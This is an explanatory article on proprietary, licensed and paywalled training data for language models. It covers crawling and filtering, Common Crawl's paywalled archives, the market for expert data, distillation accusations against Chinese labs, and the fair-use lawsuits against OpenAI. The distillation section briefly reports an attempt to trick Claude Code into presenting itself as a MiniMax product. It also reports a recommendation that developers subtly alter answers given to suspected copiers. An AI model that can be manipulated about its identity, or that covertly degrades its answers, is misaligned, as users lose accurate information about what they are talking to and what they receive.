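# Proprietary and licensed training data: model advantage and the dispute over paywalled content

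## How models use proprietary, licensed and paywalled data

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns to write by predicting text that people have already written. This text, called the corpus, can now run to trillions of words, most of them from the public web. Some developers also train on text that their rivals cannot easily get, such as archives they own, collections they pay for, and books or articles that publishers sell. Such text may make a model better, or it may add little to what is already on the open web. Publishers object that AI companies took much of it without asking or paying. The companies answer that US copyright law allows the copying.

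### One article, from web page to answer

Suppose a newspaper reports, in an article only subscribers can read, that the New York Philharmonic has appointed Gustavo Dudamel as its music director. Copyright covers the reporter's wording but not the appointment itself, because facts can't be copyrighted. Much of the legal argument is about whether a model takes the wording or the fact.

Collecting an article starts with a crawler, a program that requests web pages one after another and saves whatever the server sends back. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the company filed against The New York Times and other news publishers, describes the raw file as thousands of lines of code and hidden metadata with the article buried inside, unlike the page a reader sees. At this stage the developer has a copy of the article, but the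 model has not yet been trained on it.

The pages are then filtered. Scripts extract the block of each page that looks like prose, and they can drop the byline and copyright notice, which the publishers have made a separate legal claim. Other filters remove duplicates and low-quality pages, which may include the article. If the article is kept, software converts it into tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, and splits them into excerpts.

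The model then goes through pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a parallel case brought by book authors, describes the cycle. The model receives an excerpt such as "drink red wine with" and assigns a probability to each possible next word, for example 35% to "chicken" and 20% to "beef". The training software checks the real next word and computes the error, or loss. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right word. If the word was "beef", the loss is −ln 0.20, about 1.61; if it was "chicken", the loss is −ln 0.35, about 1.05. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights inside it, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats this process with other excerpts millions of times.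 The Dudamel article makes up about a billionth of a trillion-word corpus.

OpenAI and the publishers dispute how much of the articles a model retains. OpenAI says a model stores no excerpts, only a long series of small adjustments to its weights. That is right as a description of the mechanism, since a model contains no file of articles, but the weights can still encode a passage well enough to reproduce it. In a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' articles, and the longest passages the experts identified were 29 and 43 words. The publishers' experts also tried to extract text with more than 250 million prompts. By OpenAI's account, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those.

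These figures come from a defendant, and the two kinds of test measure different things. Chat logs show what users get from a product that OpenAI has trained to refuse requests for old articles. Forced extraction is a closer measure of what the weights hold, but it gives only a lower bound, because the weights may hold a passage that a prompt fails to extract. The models also retain a general skill at news writing. *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) quotes an internal message in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the company's models "particularly good at predicting text of news articles".

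A developer who obtains a newspaper's archive after training a model can add it through continued pretraining, which continues the same prediction task on a new or specialist corpus. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took a small model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, which included pages from news, medical or science sites. Each article has more influence in a run of that size because it makes up a larger share of the text.

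For fine-tuning, developers choose a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers or documents with good summaries, and train the model to respond in the same way. Our article might be one of the documents to summarise. The model mostly retains habits from this stage, such as how to answer a question or when to decline to recite a text.

A model's weights contain no information about events after its training data was collected, so it needs retrieval to answer a question about last night's concert. When a ChatGPT user asks about something current, the system turns the question into a search query, sends it to Microsoft's Bing, reads the short snippets that come back, requests the pages that look relevant, and writes an answer from excerpts with links. The retrieved text stays in the model's context for the length of the conversation and does not change the weights.

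Publishers can sell permission to train on an article separately from permission to retrieve it. Training uses the article during a bounded run, mixes it with the rest of the data, and cannot easily be undone. Retrieval makes a new copy whenever one is needed to answer a question and gives the text directly to the model, so a publisher can charge by use, ask for a link, or end access at any time. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training (GPTBot) and for search and browsing (OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User), so a newspaper can block GPTBot and allow the others.

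### Copyrighted, paywalled, proprietary, licensed

Arguments about training data tend to conflate the terms "copyrighted", "paywalled", "proprietary" and "licensed". Copyright is a work's legal status, and a paywall restricts readers' access to it. Data is proprietary when one organisation controls it and others cannot freely obtain it, and licensed when its user has an agreement with the rights-holder.

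*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) points out that much of the web is free to read but still copyrighted. A personal blog post, for example, is copyrighted because its author acquires the copyright by writing it. A company can therefore describe its training data as "publicly available" whether or not it had permission to use it. A dataset's licence does not settle the matter either. FineWeb, a widely used web corpus, has an open licence, but that licence covers the collection, and the people who wrote the pages in it keep their rights.

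An 1890 article in The New York Times is the opposite case, because its copyright has expired but the newspaper's digital archive shows it only to subscribers. (The Times's claim against OpenAI goes back to articles from 1928, the oldest year still in copyright when it sued in December 2023.) The same happens in science, where text that US federal employees write in their jobs is in the public domain in the United States even if a journal charges for the article.

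The prompts that people type into ChatGPT are a good example of proprietary data. OpenAI may train on them unless the user opts out (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*), and no rival can crawl them.

A licence to use text for one purpose does not necessarily cover other uses. The New York Times Annotated Corpus holds more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007, and a research consortium distributes it for non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development. OpenAI obtained a copy, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, and the publishers in the case now cite this against the company.

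### How paywalled text gets into a corpus

The simplest way for AI developers to get this data is to license it from a publisher, which then provides its archive. They can also buy works and copy them. According to a June 2025 order by Judge William Alsup, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Other methods involve no purchase, and courts have treated them differently.

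Crawlers can collect a newspaper's articles without visiting its site, because other sites reprint, syndicate or paste them. Fan and colleagues removed from a web corpus every page on sites that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, including The New York Times, then searched the rest for runs of 50 words or word-pieces matching Times pages. The share of documents containing such a match fell from 0.354% to 0.267%, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. Manual inspection showed that many of the remaining matches were republished articles.

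Then there is the crawl that receives the full page. Many news sites send the whole article to every visitor and rely on a script in the browser to check for a subscription and hide the text. A crawler that saves the page without running the script gets everything. (A site that keeps the article on its server until the reader logs in does not leak in this way.)

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has archived the web since 2007. Its crawler, CCBot, gathers between one and four billion pages every few weeks, and anyone may download the results. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that, according to the Times's lawsuit, Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Developers usually train on filtered versions of the archive, such as Google's C4 or FineWeb. The Mozilla Foundation has criticised the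 popular versions for crude filters that often remove little more than pornography and boilerplate.

In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl's archive held millions of articles from paywalled publications. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarises the investigation. Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2025), replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight*, denying that the crawler goes behind paywalls, logs in anywhere or evades restrictions. Much of the dispute is over wording. Reisner had also written that the crawler does not log in, and he called it "immune to some of the paywall mechanisms" in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl*. Both men can be right about how the crawler works even if subscriber-only articles end up in a free archive.

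Common Crawl had told publishers that removal of their articles was 50, 70 or 80 percent complete, but Reisner found no content files modified since 2016. Skrenta concedes that the organisation cannot edit its archive files after publishing them. It leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools, but the old copies remain in the archive.

Publishers who want to keep crawlers away usually begin with robots.txt, a plain text file on a website that lists which crawlers may collect which pages. A publisher can use the lines `User-agent: GPTBot` and `Disallow: /` to ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay off the whole site. About 5% of the thousand most popular websites blocked that crawler in August 2023, and more than 35% did a year later.

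A robots.txt file only asks crawlers to stay away, and some ignore it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed a claim that OpenAI had bypassed a technical barrier by ignoring such files, because the publisher Ziff Davis had not shown that they were one. The file also doesn't affect past crawls. Common Crawl follows the version in place on the day of the crawl, so a site that opted out in 2024 remains in the 2019 archives. Nor does the file cover copies of the text that may exist on other sites. A publisher also has to know which crawler to name. New York Times employees discussed OpenAI's browsing agent nine days after the company announced it in March 2023, but the newspaper took nearly a year to block it. Many sites have since started blocking crawlers on the server itself, and Cloudflare,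 which handles traffic for a large part of the web, now lets them charge crawlers for each page.

Some AI developers have downloaded books from shadow libraries, websites that distribute books and papers without the rights-holders' permission. OpenAI acknowledges that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from Library Genesis, one of the largest, but says it did not train the later models at issue in the authors' lawsuit, up to GPT-4o, on downloads from the site. Judge Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books.

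Books3 is the best-known collection of this kind. Shawn Presser, an independent programmer, released it in 2020 as a single download of roughly 196,000 books from a private file-sharing site. The research group EleutherAI then included it in the Pile, a public corpus for training language models, and Meta used Books3 to train its first Llama models. The main host took Books3 down after the Danish Rights Alliance complained in 2023, but people had been able to copy it for three years.

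### Scores and ablations

Researchers usually use a benchmark to measure whether any of this text improves a model. A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers and a rule for marking them, and the simplest score is the share the model gets right. A score means little on its own. On MMLU, a widely used test with four options per question, guessing scores 25%, so the 32% that Fan and colleagues' small model scored is only a little better than chance. Comparisons between models can also mislead if a researcher tests the rival model carelessly. Stoltz and colleagues cite a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solved certain equations faster than older methods, and 60 of those papers had understated how well the older methods do.

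In an ablation, researchers train the same model with and without one ingredient, hold everything else fixed, and attribute the difference in scores to that ingredient. Fan and colleagues trained two models of identical design on 100 billion tokens each, one on a full web corpus and the other on the same corpus without the opted-out pages. They called the difference in scores the data compliance gap. The gap depends on the size of the model, the subject of the test, and the text that replaces the excluded pages. Because both models trained on the same number of tokens, the second trained on other pages in place of the excluded ones, so the gap measures how much better the excluded text is than its replacement.

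### What developers disclose

Outsiders cannot run that experiment on a commercial model because they do not have its corpus and usually do not know what is in it. Company documents describe training data only by broad category. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 lists public internet text, material from third-party partners, and text provided by users, human trainers and researchers. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 lists similar sources, plus data the company generated itself. Neither card gives the proportions.

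Much of the finer detail about training data has come out in court. The September 2026 filings name Library Genesis, Common Crawl and the Annotated Corpus, but they are heavily redacted. The New York Times (2026), reporting on its own lawsuit, said publishers had accused OpenAI of misleading the court for two years about whether it could search its training data for their articles. The publishers asked for sanctions in July.

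Developers can release all their training data, at least if they use text they may redistribute. Kandpal and colleagues released their full eight-terabyte corpus of public-domain and openly licensed writing, along with the code that built it and the models they trained on it. Many companies publish a model's weights but withhold the data, so "open" often refers only to the weights.

California has required developers since January 2026 to post a summary of their training datasets, and another bill, AB 412, would require them to identify the copyrighted works in those datasets. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues in Techdirt that nobody could comply because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of such works. Kandpal and colleagues faced a related problem and left out whole collections because people had reposted copyrighted work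 under false licences. Mullin's objection is strong against a duty to name every rights-holder, but much weaker against a duty to publish the web addresses and book files a developer collected, because the developer can list those without knowing who owns them.

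## Does exclusive data give a lasting advantage? The case on each side

Two companies that train on the same web pages, with similar methods and computing power, should end up with similar models. Data owners, and some of the developers who buy from them, conclude that companies with text their rivals lack will take the lead. Sceptics argue that rivals usually get the useful part of such text in other ways, or that it matters little compared with better training methods. Because developers keep their training data secret, much of the evidence is indirect and comes from what companies pay for, which parts of the web they favour, and how fast competitors catch up.

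### The shared web and the closed archive

Developers have trained their models on much the same public text. Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* examined 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 64% had trained on Common Crawl. Common Crawl supplied over 80% of the tokens in GPT-3's corpus. (The Times's figure of 60% is its share of the training mix, which is lower because OpenAI sampled more often from smaller collections that it rated more highly.) Text that anyone can download can hardly give one model an advantage over others.

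Public text is also finite, as Roy Kaufman of the Copyright Clearance Center argued in January 2025 in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. He wrote that the largest systems had already trained on what was online, and that although new pages appear every second, they would do little to get AI "to the next level". Publishers hold large pools of vetted text that never reached the open web, and he expected this text to give the developers who license it a "competitive advantage". He offered no measurement of that advantage, and his employer sells developers collective licences to publishers' work.

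Evidence since he wrote counts against the idea that pretraining has stalled. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity, or average loss per token, of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. But OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase, which is a poor guide to loss on news or medical text. The faster fall also does not show that public text was enough, because better methods, more computing power or a large supply of private code could each have caused it.

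Publishers also point to what developers selected from the web. In November 2024 Ziff Davis, which owns PCMag and Mashable, released a study by its lead AI attorney, George Wukoson, and its chief technology officer, Joey Fortuna. They measured how much of four public datasets came from 15 large media groups, including News Corp, The New York Times Company and Ziff Davis itself. The datasets ranged from Common Crawl, which is almost unfiltered, through C4 to OpenWebText and OpenWebText2, which contain only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

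*AI developers favor premium media content for training* (Price, 2024) reports that the 15 groups supplied about 0.44% of Common Crawl but 12.04% of OpenWebText2, about 27 times the share. Wukoson and Fortuna also looked up each site's Domain Authority, a score out of 100 from Moz, a Ziff Davis company, that estimates how well a site will rank in search results. More than half of the domains in Common Crawl scored below 10, while 39.4% of those in OpenWebText2 scored 90 or more. Axios' *Ziff Davis study says AI firms rely on publisher data* reports that an earlier paper by the News/Media Alliance, a trade group to which Ziff Davis belongs, found that curated datasets overweighted publishers' content by a factor of 5 to almost 100.

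Wukoson and Fortuna concluded that the big AI companies had "quantifiably prioritized this content", a phrase that appears in MediaPost's *Take The Best, Leave The Rest*. That reads a lot into the datasets, because Reddit users chose the pages and OpenAI used their votes as a simple filter for quality when it built the GPT-2 corpus that OpenWebText imitates. Wukoson and Fortuna did not test whether a Times article improved a model more than an equally good page from somewhere else. More importantly, the datasets were public, so any rival could have the same pages. The figures support publishers who say that AI companies value good journalism, but they are little evidence about exclusivity. They also describe corpora from 2019 and 2020. Wukoson and Fortuna thought that "the older public training sets still influence the new models", but they could not see what the new models had trained on.

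### Conversations and commissioned expertise

Text that was never on the web is more likely to give a company a lasting lead. Every ChatGPT conversation, for example, gives OpenAI a record of what the user wanted, what the model answered and, often, whether the user accepted the answer or asked again. A company with more users collects more of these records. If it can use them to improve its product, it may attract still more users and collect more records from them.

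Such records have a market price in China. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a single record of how a user behaved, and around 10,000 yuan for a record of a whole piece of work. At those prices, 10,000 of the cheaper records would cost 10 to 30 million yuan. The article also describes a founder with a profitable AI app who asked a friend at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, where models were heading. The friend advised him to stop making products and sell his data.

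Developers also pay professionals to write examples. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网), explains why. A model can learn to program by trial and error because a computer can run the code to check whether it works. No such test exists for financial analyses or advertisements, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on people who can write them. Katya (a pseudonym), a former freelance journalist, took a job with the data supplier Mercor. She and her colleagues wrote requests that a chatbot user might make, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. Developers can use such a list, usually called a rubric, to grade a model's own attempts repeatedly.

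At the top of the market, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor's revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (2026), which cites an article in The Information. About 91% of that came from companies that build large general-purpose models, and roughly two thirds of revenue goes to the experts. In November, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the company had raised another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody's pitch is that AI is "only as useful as the human expertise behind it" and that demand for specialist knowledge grows as models improve.

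These sums reflect what developers expect from expert data, which may differ from what they get. Huxiu reports that Chinese model makers have begun to calculate returns and run ablations on the data they buy, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be poor.

Bought data is often not exclusive either. Mercor sells to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and to newer labs that compete with them. It also serves ordinary businesses, and Foody presents the overlap as a selling point: "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." Some buyers reportedly pay suppliers for sole rights, but a supplier can still lose control of the material. Mercor had a four-terabyte data breach, and Meta suspended its work with the company.

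### How rivals can do without the archive

A newspaper's scoop, such as the Philharmonic's hiring of Dudamel, stays exclusive for perhaps an hour before other outlets report it in their own words. Fan and colleagues found that most of the Times overlap survived the removal of opted-out sites, which suggests that much of the wording spreads too. Scientific data is also becoming more widely available. Commenters under Kaufman's post pointed out that funders increasingly require researchers to publish the data behind their papers, usually with no copyright restrictions, and Kaufman agreed that anyone should be free to reuse it. The argument against a lasting advantage is much weaker for material that nobody repeats, such as old trade reports, internal company records or hospital notes.

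Even text that appears nowhere else may add little to a corpus that is already huge. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives a fitted formula for a model's loss, in which the part that depends on the amount of data is about 411 / D^0.283, where D is the number of training tokens. At a trillion tokens, this part is 0.165. If a developer added the 10.8 million articles at issue in the news publishers' case against OpenAI, at about a thousand tokens each, the corpus would grow by roughly 1% and the loss would fall by about 0.0005. Doubling the corpus would cut the loss by about 0.03, some sixty times as much.

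That calculation favours the sceptics because it treats every token alike and averages over all kinds of text. A web corpus may contain very little on maritime insurance, for example, and a private archive on the subject could greatly improve a model's answers about it while barely changing the average. Bloomberg had this in mind when it trained BloombergGPT on its own financial archives. Diminishing returns are therefore a much stronger argument against a general advantage from a news archive than against an advantage in a narrow field.

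When a developer lacks text that would teach a model a skill, it can often generate a substitute. A model writes many problems and solutions, a checker removes the wrong ones, and the developer trains on the rest. This synthetic data works best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can do the checking. In legal drafting, someone still has to define a good draft, so the developer still has to pay lawyers. Simulated software environments, in which a model can try a task and get feedback on whether it succeeded, may reduce that need. Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that designs these environments, in July 2026.

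In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained models on the output of earlier models over several generations and found that the rarer parts of the original data disappeared. Checking generated text can't add facts the model never learned, so synthetic text won't contain the results of an unpublished drug trial. Developers can fill some gaps with openly licensed text, such as the collection that Kandpal and colleagues drew from 30 sources, but it also lacks facts held only in private.

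### Copying by distillation

Even if a model learns something valuable from an archive that only its developer owns, a rival may be able to copy some of what it learned through distillation. The developer has to let people use the model to earn money, and the model's answers reveal part of this knowledge. The rival sends the model a large number of prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own model on the pairs without ever seeing the archive. If private legal text taught the first model to analyse contracts, a hundred thousand of its analyses may teach the rival's model much of the same skill.

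On September 8, 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The companies allegedly got around regional blocks through resellers called transfer stations, and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

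DeepSeek's targets included legal specialisation and occupational writing, the sort of skills that US labs pay professionals to teach by writing training data. Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on output from Claude Fable 5. MiniMax collected written-out reasoning and tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of the distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, called this the sharpest line in the document, since the figure had persuaded markets that a frontier model could be built cheaply. If the agencies are right, DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence that a developer can do without expensive data, and stronger evidence that it can benefit from a rival's.

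The size of the benefit is unclear because the agencies did not estimate how much worse the Chinese models would have been without distillation. Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese labs, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of these disclosures measures distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Some details in the advisory are also inconsistent. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

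Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026). The three agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful method, but they object to breaches of terms of use and evasion of blocks. In the Reuters article, an unnamed US official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

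A leading developer can also defend against copying. The advisory recommends watching for accounts with implausibly heavy use, sharing intelligence between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. A rival can't copy a model until it has access to it, so the original developer keeps a head start of at least some months.

### Better algorithms, or better data by another name

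In December 2026 the sceptics gained support from Anthropic, a leading developer. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, fewer than outsiders had estimated.

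Kaplan replied to OpenAI's proposal that labs pace their progress by limiting pretraining loss, arguing that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) includes his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. The large gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts problems, gets feedback and adjusts.

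OpenAI's models became far more capable without becoming noticeably better at predicting text, which weakens the case that a news archive will set the next model apart. It weakens the case for expert data less, because reinforcement learning needs problems to attempt and a way to mark the attempts. Huxiu reports that model makers now order tasks, simulated environments and verifiers where they used to order labels. A developer with better private tasks might therefore get better results from the same algorithm.

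The word "algorithmic" can also cover improvements in data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as anything that lets a developer reach a given capability with less computing power, and includes filtering the training data as an example. If Kaplan uses the term as broadly, some of what he calls algorithmic progress is better data. Either way, he compared algorithms with computing power and did not separate out the contribution of private text. Anthropic has published no figures for what each technique added, as the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報) noted in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

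Competitors need less computing power each year to catch up. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability drops about sixfold a year, so a capability that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the drop at 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, based on the model that reached each level with the least computing power. The higher estimate probably includes some copying, since a model distilled from a stronger one appears to need little computing power if the stronger one's training isn't counted. Both estimates describe how fast others reach a level that the leader has already passed. The leader benefits from better methods too, so an advantage in data could persist at the frontier even as last year's capabilities take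 far less computing power to match.

### What each side has to show

To support a claim of lasting advantage, a data owner would need to compare models of current size trained with and without the data, and only a few companies could do this. Fan and colleagues in Switzerland and a team in Norway have made such comparisons on smaller models, but the gain may shrink once the rest of the corpus is large enough to cover the same material. The model trained without the private text should also get the best available substitute, such as republished articles, openly licensed text or synthetic examples. Otherwise the experiment may show only that more text is better than less. The gap must also persist after the model's release. If rivals can match the model on that subject within a few months by training on its answers, the data has given its owner only a temporary lead, though that may still be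 worth paying for.

Sceptics also need more than equal scores on general tests, which are weak evidence of ability in contract law or oncology. They need a model that was not trained on the private archive but does as well, in the field where the archive ought to help most, as one that was. To show that distillation erases an advantage, they would have to test the copy on questions unlike the ones used to train it, because a copy can pick up the original's tone and format without its knowledge. To use Kaplan's statement against data owners, they would need Anthropic or another lab to measure separately the gains from new methods and the gains from newly bought tasks.

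## Should developers pay for paywalled text? The case on each side

Publishers want developers to pay for training on paywalled articles and books, even when the text adds only a little to the model. Developers reply that nobody owes a fee for learning from what others wrote. Much of this argument now takes place in the lawsuits that The New York Times, the Authors Guild (a writers' organisation) and others have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, where Judge Stein has yet to rule on the main question. Groups outside the case sent Stein 56 amicus briefs advising the court. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the companies and 8 for neither. Kang writes for Authors Alliance, a non-profit that filed one of the briefs supporting the companies.

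The briefs are about fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. A ruling on fair use won't settle what developers ought to do. The *Amicus Brief of IP Law Professors* (2025), from an earlier case against Meta, argues that fair use concerns the production of knowledge and not "fairness" in general.

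### Who pays for the work

A newspaper pays for an investigation long before it knows whether anyone will read it. It recovers the money through subscriptions, which people buy because the paywall stops them from reading for free. The Association of American Publishers and three other groups told Stein that free training moves value to industries that "neither incurred the costs nor assumed the risks" of producing the work (reprinted in Albanese, 2026, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*).

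In a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that the labour of collecting facts earns no copyright in them. A newspaper may therefore report the findings of a rival's investigation in its own words without paying. Publishers can accept that and still object to training, because a developer copies the whole article, including the wording from which a model learns to write like a reporter.

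Developers can also point out that training takes nothing from a newspaper, which can still sell the article afterwards. Publishers answer that the harm falls on articles not yet written. Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) argues that courts should count what society loses when AI weakens its own sources. Its example is Wikipedia, and it quotes the Times reporter Tiffany Hsu, who wrote that AI companies exploit the encyclopedia "to train its own competitors". But Wikipedia is free to read and volunteers write it, so a licence fee could not replace the readers who might have become its editors.

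### Learning from what one reads

Young reporters learn the trade partly by reading other people's articles, and nobody charges them for what they learn. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that software should have the same freedom, and that rights-holders should not be able to restrict learning "by anyone". On this view, most of what a model takes from an article is a pattern or a fact, such as how an obituary opens or who conducts the New York Philharmonic. Library groups have also supported the developers. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, lists the American Library Association and the Association of Research Libraries among the groups backing OpenAI and Microsoft. A year earlier, the Library Copyright Alliance's *Thomson Reuters and West v. Ross Amicus Brief* supported Ross Intelligence, an AI company that the owner of the legal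 database Westlaw had sued.

The comparison with a human reader overlooks that a developer has to make several copies of an article, while a reporter can read it without making any. In response, Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, cites two decades of US cases on tools such as plagiarism checkers and book search, in which courts allowed copying that did not bring the author's expression to a new audience. Sag, a law professor at Emory University, formally supports neither party, but according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, OpenAI included the brief in a published selection of 20 filings that favour fair use. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which lobbies for rights-holders, replies that AI training differs from those older cases and serves no new purpose.

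Some authors accept that models need good text but want payment for it. Barcott (2025), in *How the Emerging Market for AI Training Data is Eroding Big Tech's 'Fair Use' defence*, quotes OpenAI's statement to the UK Parliament that training today's leading models without copyrighted material would be "impossible". People can't live without food either, Barcott writes, "but we do need to pay the grocer". The comparison is imperfect, because a grocer who gives away bread has less bread, while a publisher whose article is copied still has the article. A textbook is a better comparison, because students owe nothing for the ideas they learn from it, but someone has bought the book.

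### The price of permission

In early 2024 Anthropic could still argue in court that there was no market in training data. Its expert, the economist Steven Peterson, called such a market "impracticable". OpenAI then signed deals with several news publishers, and HarperCollins agreed to let Microsoft train on some of its non-fiction for three years at $5,000 a title. Barcott, three of whose books developers had used without permission, sees that price as proof that free training costs authors money. The Copyright Alliance told Stein that "robust" licensing markets now exist.

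Sag objects that developers pay for some licences to get access or to end litigation, so those deals do not establish a wider market in permission to train. A developer might well pay a newspaper for clean files and a live feed even if it needed no licence to train on the articles. The objection fits the news deals better than the HarperCollins deal, in which Barcott describes the payment as a price for the right to train.

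The argument from lost fees can also be circular. A publisher says free training harms it by depriving it of a licence fee, but it is owed that fee only if the developer needed a licence, which is the question in dispute. The law professors in the Meta case argued that copyright owners have no right to a market in intermediate copies, which are made on the way to a new kind of use. But in 1994 a federal appeals court ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers already sold permission for such copying through the Copyright Clearance Center. The Center is now one of the groups behind the publishers' brief to Stein.

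Sag also calls licensing "at internet scale" impossible. That is hard to dispute for billions of web pages by millions of authors. The argument is much weaker for paywalled text, because a newspaper with a paywall already sells access and can license most of its archive in one contract.

At the HarperCollins price, licensing the 196,000 books in Books3 for three years would still cost about $980 million, which a few companies could pay but a university laboratory could not. In a filing that urges Stein to find training fair, the United States (2026) argues that misreading fair use in a way that constrains the development of language models would hold back science and American prosperity. The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, sided with the news publishers and argued that unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem, Kang reports. For example, a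 developer that takes text for free can undercut one that pays. Training is expensive even when the text is free, because developers still have to pay for chips. Fees would probably matter most to small teams that build specialist models, because they have the least money.

### Does training harm the market for the work?

If a reader asks ChatGPT about Dudamel's appointment and never opens the newspaper's article, the newspaper loses a visit and perhaps a subscription. Copyright offers it little help if the answer gives the news in different words, because copyright doesn't protect facts. OpenAI's count of 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million conversations is good evidence that ChatGPT rarely copies articles word for word, but it reveals little about lost readers, since a paraphrase can replace an article just as well.

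Retrieval is more likely than training to cause this loss. Training is a bigger threat to works that stay useful for years. Someone who has learned grammar or French cooking from a chatbot may never buy the books it was trained on.

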